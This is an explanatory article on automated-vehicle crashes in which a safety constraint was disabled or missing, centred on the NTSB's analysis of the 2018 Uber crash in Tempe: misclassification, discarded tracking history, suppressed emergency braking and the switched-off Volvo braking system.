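# Automated-vehicle crashes in which a safety constraint was disabled or missing

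## What a safety constraint is in a driving system, and who investigates when one fails

A safety constraint in a driving system is a condition the vehicle must keep to while it pursues its trip. If the goal is to cross town, the constraints include braking for a person in the road and keeping to the speed limit. Human drivers know many such constraints, most of which they never learned as rules. A car that steers and brakes by software has only the ones its makers built in and left on. The person behind the wheel, if there is one, has to handle the rest.

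Some self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles have crashed while a safety constraint was turned off or had never existed. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive. In early 2024, two Ford cars running on partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed without braking. Finding the missing constraint in these cases requires knowing where in the system it should have been.

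### From sensor to brake

After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined Uber's software stage by stage. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is a good guide to how automated driving systems work in general.

A driving system first has to detect what is around it. Uber's car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser light. The radars had a range of up to 180 metres in a narrow beam, and the lidar a little over 100 metres. Software combined the readings (sensor fusion) so that one sensor could make up for what another missed.

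At this point the system has detected only an object and its location. Classification assigns the object a type, which in Uber's software was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Tracking links successive detections of the object to calculate its speed and heading. The software then uses the type and track to predict the object's path. Uber's engineers had given most types a typical goal, so the software would predict, for instance, that a car in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own intended route and changes the route or the speed where they conflict. Finally, the system sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

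A car travelling at 40 mph is 60 metres behind a cyclist riding at 12 mph in the same lane. The car gains about 12.5 metres every second, so it will reach the cyclist in a little under five seconds. If every stage works, the software recognises a cyclist, predicts slow movement along the lane, and plans to slow down or move over. If the software mistakes the cyclist for a roadside sign, it predicts no movement, the planner finds no conflict, and the car doesn't brake even though its brakes work. A rule such as "brake for cyclists" can be correctly written in the planner and still have no effect because the software misidentified the cyclist at an earlier stage.

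The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a warning or braking action when there is no real hazard. A car that brakes hard for an overhead sign may cause a crash behind it. Designers therefore make the system wait until its confidence reaches a set threshold before it acts. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more real hazards or responds to them late. Better sensors and software reduce both errors, but no threshold eliminates both, so someone still has to choose one at each stage of development.

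### Assistance, automation and the SAE levels

Uber wanted its system to do all of the driving. The aids in ordinary cars do much less, and three of them recur in crash investigations. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an imminent collision but does not brake. For example, it sounds a chime if traffic ahead stops while the driver is looking at the radio. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver still does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a convenience feature that holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car when needed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. If the driver sets it to 65 mph and comes up behind a lorry doing 55, the car slows and follows until the lorry turns off.

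These aids can need different amounts of evidence even when they share sensors. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that on the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the warning can sound for a moving object that only the radar has detected, while AEB needs both camera and radar data. The stricter requirement for AEB is reasonable because needless hard braking endangers other people, while a needless chime annoys the driver. But it also makes AEB harder to trigger, even though AEB is more able to prevent a crash.

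SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The level names below come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which US regulators have adopted.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver drives; the car may warn or brake for a moment | A car with only FCW and AEB |
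| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest | ACC alone |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and takes over at any time | ACC with lane centring, as in Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under set conditions; a person takes over when prompted | A system that drives in motorway jams and hands back when the jam clears |
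| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under set conditions and needs nobody to take over | A driverless taxi that stays within one city |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever a person could | A car with no limits of road or weather |

A system at Levels 3 to 5 is an automated driving system (ADS). The main division is between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 a person must watch the road constantly. Makers of Level 2 systems try to enforce this with a driver monitoring system (DMS). Ford's uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes.

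The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may pass through several levels on a single trip. It also describes the role the design gives a person, regardless of what that person is doing. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". At Level 2, the driver is therefore responsible for the constraint "do not hit the stopped car" even when not paying attention.

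SAE's levels of driving automation don't cover automatic emergency braking (AEB), because it steps in only for a moment, or forward collision warning (FCW), because it only gives a warning. From Level 3 up, SAE counts crash avoidance as part of the driving system. Below Level 3, an owner cannot tell from a car's level whether emergency braking is on.

A test vehicle is hard to place in the table. The NTSB judged that Uber intended its system to be Level 4, but the software was unfinished, and an employee sat at the wheel to catch its failures. The employee's job was much like supervising a Level 2 system.

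The "set conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are usually called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. Around Tempe, Uber limited its cars to routes it had mapped in advance and speeds of no more than 45 mph, and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict driving in the dark. The software enforced only some of these limits. The system would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator was responsible for keeping it out of a rainstorm. When an ADS cannot or should not continue, because of a fault or because it has reached the limit of its ODD, it should try to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping.

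### How a constraint goes missing

Engineers can't directly program or test the goal "do not hit people", because the software needs to know which readings count as a person and where a person is likely to step out. They turn the goal into a requirement, such as "expect pedestrians at crosswalks", and write a predictor that gives anyone standing near a crosswalk a likely path over the road. Suppose the predictor works at all forty crosswalks where test drivers try it, but the car then hits a man who walks out between two parked vans halfway down the block. The car has still met its requirement, which covered only crosswalks.

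"Expect pedestrians at crosswalks" is a written, or explicit, constraint. The car must also avoid hitting people who cross elsewhere, but this constraint is implicit: everyone assumed it and nobody made it a requirement. More testing of the same sort would not have exposed the gap, because the team based its tests on the written requirement, which mentioned only crosswalks. There may be further gaps in what the system treats as a "pedestrian". A classifier trained on people walking may not recognise someone on a kick scooter or someone who has fallen over.

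The predictor for people in mid-block is an omitted constraint because the team never built it. A disabled constraint exists in the vehicle, but a person or other software has switched it off, suppressed it or overridden it. The NTSB found that the driver of a Mach-E can turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB) after starting the car, and that BlueCruise will still steer and control the speed. AEB comes back on at the next start.

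A disabled safety constraint can normally be traced to a switch, a setting or a line of code, and often an engineer can explain the decision. A missing constraint leaves no such trace, so investigators have to infer its absence from what the vehicle failed to do, or learn from the vehicle's makers that the function never existed. Turning a disabled constraint back on may be quick, unless it was off because it interfered with something else, but a missing one has to be designed, built and tested from scratch.

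A safety constraint can be missing from the specification (what the system must do), the configuration (how its parts and settings fit together), or the deployment (where the vehicle runs, who uses it and under what supervision). The crosswalk car lacks a constraint in its specification. If it also has factory automatic emergency braking (AEB) that stops for anyone in front of the bumper, the gap may never cause an injury. If a technician then turns AEB off because it keeps interrupting the new software, the configuration lacks the constraint too. An alert operator could still brake in time, but the company weakens that safeguard if it deploys the car at night, on a street where people cross anywhere, with an operator who has grown used to uneventful drives.

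The NTSB calls such overlapping protections layers of safety redundancy, and holds that the effect of removing one depends on what the remaining layers can do. A crash of this kind therefore seldom results from only one missing constraint, and deciding which loss to call the cause takes some judgement.

### Who investigates, and what a finding means

In the United States, the NTSB makes that judgement. It is an independent federal agency, established in 1967, with no regulatory power. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators collect facts at the scene and afterwards, analyse them, determine a probable cause and issue safety recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, states or companies. Staff then follow up and argue for adoption, but recipients may decline. The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. It takes on only about 60 accidents a year outside aviation,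 including railway, ship and pipeline accidents, so its road investigations are few and detailed, and provide little evidence of how often a given failure occurs.

Investigators also depend on the manufacturer for much of their evidence. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the recorded data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered.

The NTSB does not investigate crimes or assign blame, and the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this bar only to the report that contains the Board's determinations and lets lawyers offer the investigators' factual reports in court, so a jury may see a car's speed log but not the Board's conclusion about why the car failed to stop.

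Probable cause is the NTSB's formal statement of why a crash happened. A crash can have more than one, since *49 C.F.R. § 831.4* refers to "one or more probable causes". A contributing factor is a separate finding of a condition that helped cause the crash but was not, in the Board's view, the main explanation. Many other findings identify a risk without calling it a cause or a contributing factor. In the Tempe report, the operator's failure to watch the road is the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment is a contributing factor. The loss of the factory braking system is mentioned by name only among the findings, as something that "increased the risks" of testing.

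The ranking does not measure fault either. In Tempe and in both Ford crashes, the probable cause begins with the human, as one would expect when the design relies entirely on a person to watch the road. This does not mean the vehicle had every protection it could have had.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle itself. It writes the federal safety standards that new vehicles must meet, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls, in which manufacturers repair a whole model or fleet. Its defect investigators look for a flaw that puts people at unreasonable risk, and one crash may be only a small part of their evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board noted that in 2019 NHTSA had no required standard for forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking or automated driving systems. NHTSA has since issued one for automatic emergency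 braking.

States govern drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads, and some license the testing of automated vehicles. Their rules for testing varied widely at first. In 2019 California required a permit, Pennsylvania had a voluntary application that every company testing there had submitted, and Arizona required nothing beyond the ordinary traffic rules if a company kept a person in the car. The NTSB was concerned that, because the federal government oversees the vehicle and the state oversees the driver, it may be unclear who is responsible for a test car that a computer and an employee control together.

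California has since gone further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Light vehicles need 50,000 test miles in each phase, and the manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV may also restrict a fleet's size and the places, speeds and weather in which it runs, so the state can now impose a constraint on deployed vehicles that the manufacturer left out of the specification.

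## Object classes and predicted paths: how Uber's test car misread a pedestrian in Tempe

In the Tempe crash, the Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. The failure was in the software that classified her as a type of object and used that classification to predict her path. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

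At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue. The road was dry and lit by street lights. She was crossing from the median, about 115 metres south of the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, with the ADS in control and an operator at the wheel. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right and had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and one through lane before she reached the car's lane.

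### From class to goal to path

Uber's software gave each object a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other"), and most classes had a typical goal. According to the NTSB, the software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already located it, to generate several possible paths. It updated these paths as new detections came in.

Goals let the software predict an object's path before it has measured much movement. A car in a lane nearly always continues along it, so one detection is enough to predict that. The software can then use the car's history to correct the goal. If the car has been drifting towards the lane line for a second, it is probably changing lanes.

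Uber's design also had some rules for difficult cases, and these contributed most to the misreading of the pedestrian in Tempe. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. For example, if it relabelled a vehicle as a bicycle, it predicted the bicycle's path as though the sensors had only just detected it. If the object was still the same one, this discarded good evidence of where it was heading. The rule had some justification, because a new label may mean that the sensors have detected a different object.

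The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", because it had not identified them and so did not know how they typically behave. It treated them as static and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. This is suitable for a bush or a traffic cone, and it keeps the car from reacting to every unidentified thing at the roadside. But it also means that the software would ignore an unidentified object moving towards the car's lane until the object got there.

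The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still use a person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

### The 4.4 seconds before the emergency

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from Uber's recorded data. The table shows each change in the object's class or predicted path, and each entry holds until the next one.

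| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Static and along the left through lane, alternating |
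| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres out from the median kerb and the car was a little over 100 metres away. The radar estimated her speed. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software treated her as a new object with no history and could not determine her velocity. So for the next second it predicted that she would stay where she was, well to the left of the car's lane.

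At 4.2 seconds the software reclassified her as a vehicle and again could not use her history. The classification then held for 0.3 seconds, long enough for the software to use a short history and the goal it assigned to vehicles. It predicted that she would travel up the left through lane, parallel to the car, when she had just stepped into that lane to cross it. Over the next second or so the classification changed several times between vehicle and "other", and the prediction alternated between an object standing still and one driving north, neither of which would cross the car's path.

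The road measurements in the NTSB's report allow a rough check on what the software could have predicted from the positions it discarded. The two turn lanes were about 6 metres wide in total. Herzberg was 3 metres from the kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, so she was walking at about 1.75 metres per second, a brisk pace. If she kept to that pace in a straight line, she would cover nearly 7 metres more before the car arrived. Each through lane was about 4 metres wide, so this would put her past the middle of the car's lane. The calculation is the same for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. The software could have made this prediction almost four seconds before impact if it had kept her earlier positions and extended the line.

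IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* treats the loss of tracking history as the worst part of the design, because it kept the system from calculating that a collision was likely. The table suggests that the goals assigned to each class mattered about as much. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle and had an unbroken history of her moving nearly 2 metres sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal for bicycles seems to have outweighed the measured movement, though the NTSB cautions that its timeline omits many factors used in prediction, so the exact weighting is uncertain.

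At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software again classed her as "other" from the lidar data, so it predicted that she would stay put, and the planner worked out a course around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, into that course. The plan remained valid for the next two data points. At 1.2 seconds, the software classed her as a bicycle again, and she was fully in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency when the car was a little over 20 metres from her.

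Even this last prediction was of a bicycle in the car's lane. The system detected the danger from her current position, without predicting that she was crossing. It then suppressed braking for one second, which was a separate part of the design. The car had already slowed by about 1.5 mph when the system detected the danger, but only because the planner was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

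Darkness may have contributed to the software's changing classifications of Herzberg, but it cannot explain why the software failed to follow her movement. She becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, so the camera may have added little before then. Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they do not need street lighting. The ADS reported no sensor failures on the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

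### Could the car recognise jaywalkers?

Most people who know of this crash have heard a shorter explanation. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". IEEE Spectrum made the stronger claim that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. NBC Boston presented the same claim as a quotation from an NTSB document.

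The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report that preceded the final one, states that the system did not classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, and adds that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats this explanation in nearly the same words just after its timeline.

Both reports also describe a design that doesn't fit the claim. They state that pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but that the software might predict a path for them from their observed velocity if it continually detected them as pedestrians. That rule would be pointless if the software could never label anyone a pedestrian there. In the analysis in its final report, the NTSB accepts that the system could detect and identify pedestrians. It says the system failed to identify this one because object identification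 is hard for any ADS.

The description of the design is more specific than the one-line explanation and is probably the better guide. If so, the software did not assign Herzberg a crossing goal because there was no crosswalk, but the lack of a crosswalk did not affect how it classified her. It is still unclear why the software never labeled her a "pedestrian" from the lidar data. The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause, because the software had separate classes for people on bicycles and people on foot, and she had some features of each. The NTSB does not give this as the reason.

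The software could predict a midblock crossing for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. It is therefore too simple to say that the car could not recognise jaywalkers. Adding a "jaywalker" category would not have fixed two other problems with Uber's rules. If a person's class alternated between "pedestrian" and "other", the software would still have discarded their history at every change. It could also still have assigned a cyclist riding straight across the road the goal of riding along it.

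Some safety engineers thought the design relied too heavily on classes. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, argued that a car needs only two classes for now: things it must not hit, and things it may hit, such as blown snow or plastic bags. This is a fair objection to treating an unidentified object as harmless, but two classes would not have been enough to save Herzberg, because she was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact. The car had to predict from her motion that she would enter the lane.

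Peter Ladkin came closer to the problem in the message Driscoll was replying to. He pointed out that if the software starts again each time an object's class changes, it has no reliable trajectory for that object. The system therefore could not apply a general rule for recognizing that the car would hit a moving object, whatever the object was. Such a rule would cover cases in which classification fails. Classification would still be useful for predicting what a stationary pedestrian or a parked car might do next.

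### What Uber already knew about people crossing midblock

Uber trained its test-car operators to watch for pedestrians both on and away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the training scenarios, along with bicyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules. Operators also told investigators that they encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB's final report describes these encounters as routine in one place and occasional in another.

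By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The site also gave some reason to expect pedestrians. The median had a decorative brick feature that looked like a footpath, although signs beside it directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch of road in 24 hours, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. After the crash the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

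The crash records contained no such warning. No pedestrian had been injured or killed on that stretch of road in ten years. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but had not struck a pedestrian in any of them. This is weak evidence that the software could handle people crossing midblock, because there is no crash to record if an operator brakes for a jaywalker or the jaywalker waits for the car to pass. Fifty thousand runs can show that a hazard exists without showing which part of the system has been preventing crashes.

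Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to traffic, and the NTSB lists her crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, among the contributing factors. The law also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", even if the pedestrian has broken the rules. This constraint was explicit in state law, and Uber taught its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing midblock. However, its engineers omitted the constraint from the software by not including a midblock crossing among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian.

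Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash predictable in a concurring statement to the report. He noted that more than 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and away from crosswalks. An engineer who assigned pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks therefore left out the setting where most of the deaths occur.

The NTSB expects a system under development to have limitations, and it did not fault Uber simply for having software that misclassified a pedestrian. This partly supports a defense Uber could make, that the software was unfinished and the operator was there to cover what it could not yet do. But the NTSB found that the company "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of those limitations and should have added other layers of protection to compensate for them. In that finding, it cited the misclassification and the wrong predicted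 path as examples of the risk Uber failed to manage. It did not include them in the probable cause, and they come under the contributing factors only indirectly, through the company's inadequate risk assessment.

### The repair and Uber's simulation

Before resuming tests on public roads in December 2018, Uber changed the software so that it could give a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the possible goal of crossing midblock. The software also now kept all of an object's previous locations when its class changed, and used them together with the class to predict its path. The NTSB also mentions improved detection of pedestrians and bicycles in its operations report.

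The two changes to path prediction address different failures. Adding a midblock goal helps only once the software has recognised a pedestrian. It never did in Tempe, so this change would not have helped there unless the classifier had also improved. Retaining an object's history helps even when its class is wrong or unstable, as it was for most of the sequence. But for about a second the software steadily classified the pedestrian as a bicycle and still predicted the wrong path, which suggests that it also has to give history enough weight relative to the goal.

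When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said this version would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

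Uber ran this simulation itself and reported the result to the NTSB. It was the obvious party to do so because it had the crash data and the software, but it also had an interest in the result. The simulation tested only one crash, which Uber's engineers had already studied. They could have fixed the software for this sequence of events without making it reliable for a person in a wheelchair or a child running out from between parked cars.

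The simulation also can't show which change mattered. The September version included changes beyond those to history and goals, and Uber had planned some of these others before the crash. In the simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early. If it then kept that classification, even the old rules might have predicted from her velocity that she would cross. A more informative test would have given the new path-prediction software the same unstable series of classes that the old system produced on the night of the crash, to see whether it could predict her path without identifying her correctly.

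When Uber resumed road testing, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Those limits still applied when the NTSB published its report in late 2019, so Uber had not yet tested the repaired software on the road at the speed of the crash. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division.

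## Emergency braking suppressed and switched off: the last 1.2 seconds in Tempe

When Uber's software registered an emergency in Tempe, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from Elaine Herzberg. It hit her 1.2 seconds later at 39 mph. Two systems in the car could have braked hard in that time. Uber's automated driving system controlled the brakes but was programmed not to use them fully. Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was switched off, as it was whenever Uber's system drove.

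News reports at the time confused the disabling of Volvo's braking functions with Uber's restrictions on its own software. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), a Reuters story, reported that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking "in the Volvo XC90" to reduce erratic behaviour. The Los Angeles Times blamed the failure to stop on a disabled automatic braking system without making clear whose system it meant. Both drew on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which describes the two systems separately. According to the report, Uber said it restricted its own software to reduce erratic behaviour, but no reason is given for the disabling of Volvo's functions.

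### How Uber's system handled an emergency

Uber's software could brake by itself, but it could not decelerate the car at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g). It also had a jerk limit, which kept the deceleration from increasing faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum the software allowed.

According to the NTSB, the software used the same two limits to define an emergency. A situation qualified if avoiding a collision would require braking harder, or increasing the braking faster, than the limits allowed. The software then began "action suppression", holding back any planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path.

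If the hazard was still there after that second, the software checked whether it could avoid the collision within its limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert for the operator and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking at its maximum to make the collision less severe.

Under these rules, the car would almost never brake hard for a real hazard that persisted. Suppose a lorry has stopped across the lane and the test car would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared to avoid it. That exceeds the limit, so the software waits. At 45 mph the car travels 20 metres during the wait, and it would then have to brake even harder. The software would brake only if the danger had eased by then, for instance because the lorry had started to move. Otherwise, Uber relied on the operator.

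In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 40.5 mph. The car had slowed during the wait because of a planned right turn. The software still could not avoid Herzberg within its limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether the slowdown had begun by then.

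The NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's description. The only alert came a second later, too late for anyone to react.

### Why Uber held the brakes back

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms might cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres. The preliminary report's phrase "erratic vehicle behavior" probably refers to the same concern.

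The two accounts differ more in how they describe the design. In May 2018 the NTSB reported that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes a one-second wait, a second check and a late alert. It also puts the emergency at 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 1.3, and gives the braking threshold as 7 metres per second squared instead of 6.5. Uber's first description left out the steps but was roughly right about the result, since an emergency that persisted would not lead to hard braking.

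There was a good case for caution about needless braking. In his post to the system-safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin expected that frequent needless braking would cause many rear-end crashes. Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This doesn't establish that needless braking was to blame, because the NTSB doesn't report what the test cars were doing just before each crash.

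Employees also described false alarms to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former members of Uber's self-driving unit for a November 2018 report. Several said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, and one engineer said the car might stop for such a shadow. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the car stopped only for actual branches in the road.

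The same report raises a second possible motive, passenger comfort. The unit's leaders were planning a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and a public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at the public event. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

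The engineers gave a safety reason for the suppression, though the timing suggests that ride comfort may also have played a part. They wrote that emergency actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The NTSB's later reports do not give comfort as a reason for the suppression. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a car that keeps braking for shadows is both unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow.

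False alarms are a reason to wait for confirmation before braking hard, but a much weaker reason to withhold the brakes after the software has spent a second checking and still predicts a collision. By then the alarm is more likely to be real than when the wait began, and if it is real, braking can only reduce the harm to the person in front. The NTSB similarly accepted that a momentary wait may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that the wait reduced safety, particularly when the system also would not brake for an unavoidable crash.

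Uber could also have made the car's braking depend on the traffic behind it. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests that a car should brake readily for a possible obstacle when nobody is behind it, and require more certainty when another car is following closely. An automated car has rear-facing sensors, so it can check this more reliably than a human driver. The NTSB describes no such condition in Uber's design.

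### What each limit cost: an estimate

The table below estimates how much speed the car could have lost in the last 1.2 seconds. These estimates are the writer's, not the NTSB's. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Each row assumes that the car starts braking at that moment from 43.2 mph.

| Braking rule | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the point of impact |
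|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits that night (jerk 5 m/s³, braking 7 m/s²) | 40 m | 35 mph |
| Later jerk limit (20 m/s³), same braking cap | 30 m | 23 mph |
| No jerk limit, same braking cap | 27 m | 17 mph |
| Full braking at once (0.92 g) | 21 m | Stops just short |

The last row assumes the car immediately slows at the average deceleration that Tempe police calculated for it on this road. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the row shows a physical limit that no engineer could have achieved.

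The first row comes from two formulas. While the braking force is still building, after *t* seconds the car has lost 2.5*t*² metres per second of speed and travelled 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres in 1.24 seconds and loses 3.8 metres per second, or between 8 and 9 mph. When it hits her, it is decelerating at 6.2 metres per second squared, still below the cap of 7.

The jerk limit mattered more than the braking cap. Raising the cap alone would have changed nothing, because the car had no time to reach it. Raising the jerk limit to 20 would have cut the impact speed by 12 mph, to 23 mph. Raising the cap to 0.92 g as well would have cut it further, to about 15 mph.

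Both limits made little difference after the one-second wait, because the car had only 3.5 metres left before impact. Even instant full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed to about 36 mph at best. Removing the wait but keeping Uber's limits would not have helped much either, as the car would still have hit Herzberg at 35 mph, compared with the recorded 39 mph.

Even that small gain depends on removing the rule against braking hard for an unavoidable crash. The car needed 40 metres to stop and had 22, so without the wait the software would have moved straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. It would have done the same under the later jerk limit, because the car would still have needed 30 metres. To get from 39 mph to 23 mph, Uber had to change the wait, the jerk limit and the rule on unavoidable crashes.

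The estimate leaves out the car's gentle slowing for the turn. Counting that as a head start on braking lowers the first figure to about 30 mph and the second to about 22 mph. This narrows the gap, but the jerk limit still makes a large difference. The estimate also assumes that Herzberg would have been in the same place when the car arrived. In the second row, the car arrives about a quarter of a second later than it actually did. At her walking pace, she would have been about 40 centimetres further on by then, so the car might have struck her only a glancing blow or missed her.

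The limits also determined how early the software had to recognise the danger. By the same method, a car at 44.6 mph needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's limits that night, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The software was then still predicting that a bicycle would travel up the next lane. Gentle braking is workable in a system that predicts well, but Uber's system often could not.

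### Volvo's system and the reasons for switching it off

Volvo built the XC90 with a collision-avoidance system called City Safety, which included forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking and could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. The system worked normally when a person drove the test car. When Uber's automated driving system took over, all of Volvo's driver-assistance functions switched off automatically, but the airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up.

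Volvo and Uber both told investigators that Uber's self-driving system and Volvo's automatic braking were incompatible for two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands. Uber gave a more general explanation in November 2019, telling Streetsblog USA that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's automatic braking.

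The second reason, the missing priority rule, applies only to AEB, because FCW issues a warning and sends no command to the brakes. The radar problem affected both systems, since both needed to detect what was ahead.

Ladkin thought there was a sound engineering argument for switching off one of two overlapping safety systems. If both run, engineers have to check every combination of their states for danger, which can be an enormous task. For example, if one system starts to steer around an obstacle just as the other brakes hard, the result may be worse than either response alone. But if engineers switch one system off, the remaining one will handle some situations worse than the other would have. Ladkin himself preferred to use different radar frequencies.

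No federal standard required the functions that Uber switched off. The company told investigators that every system the standards did require remained in operation. Uber could therefore remove a protection that any buyer of the same car would have had, without breaking an equipment rule.

### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

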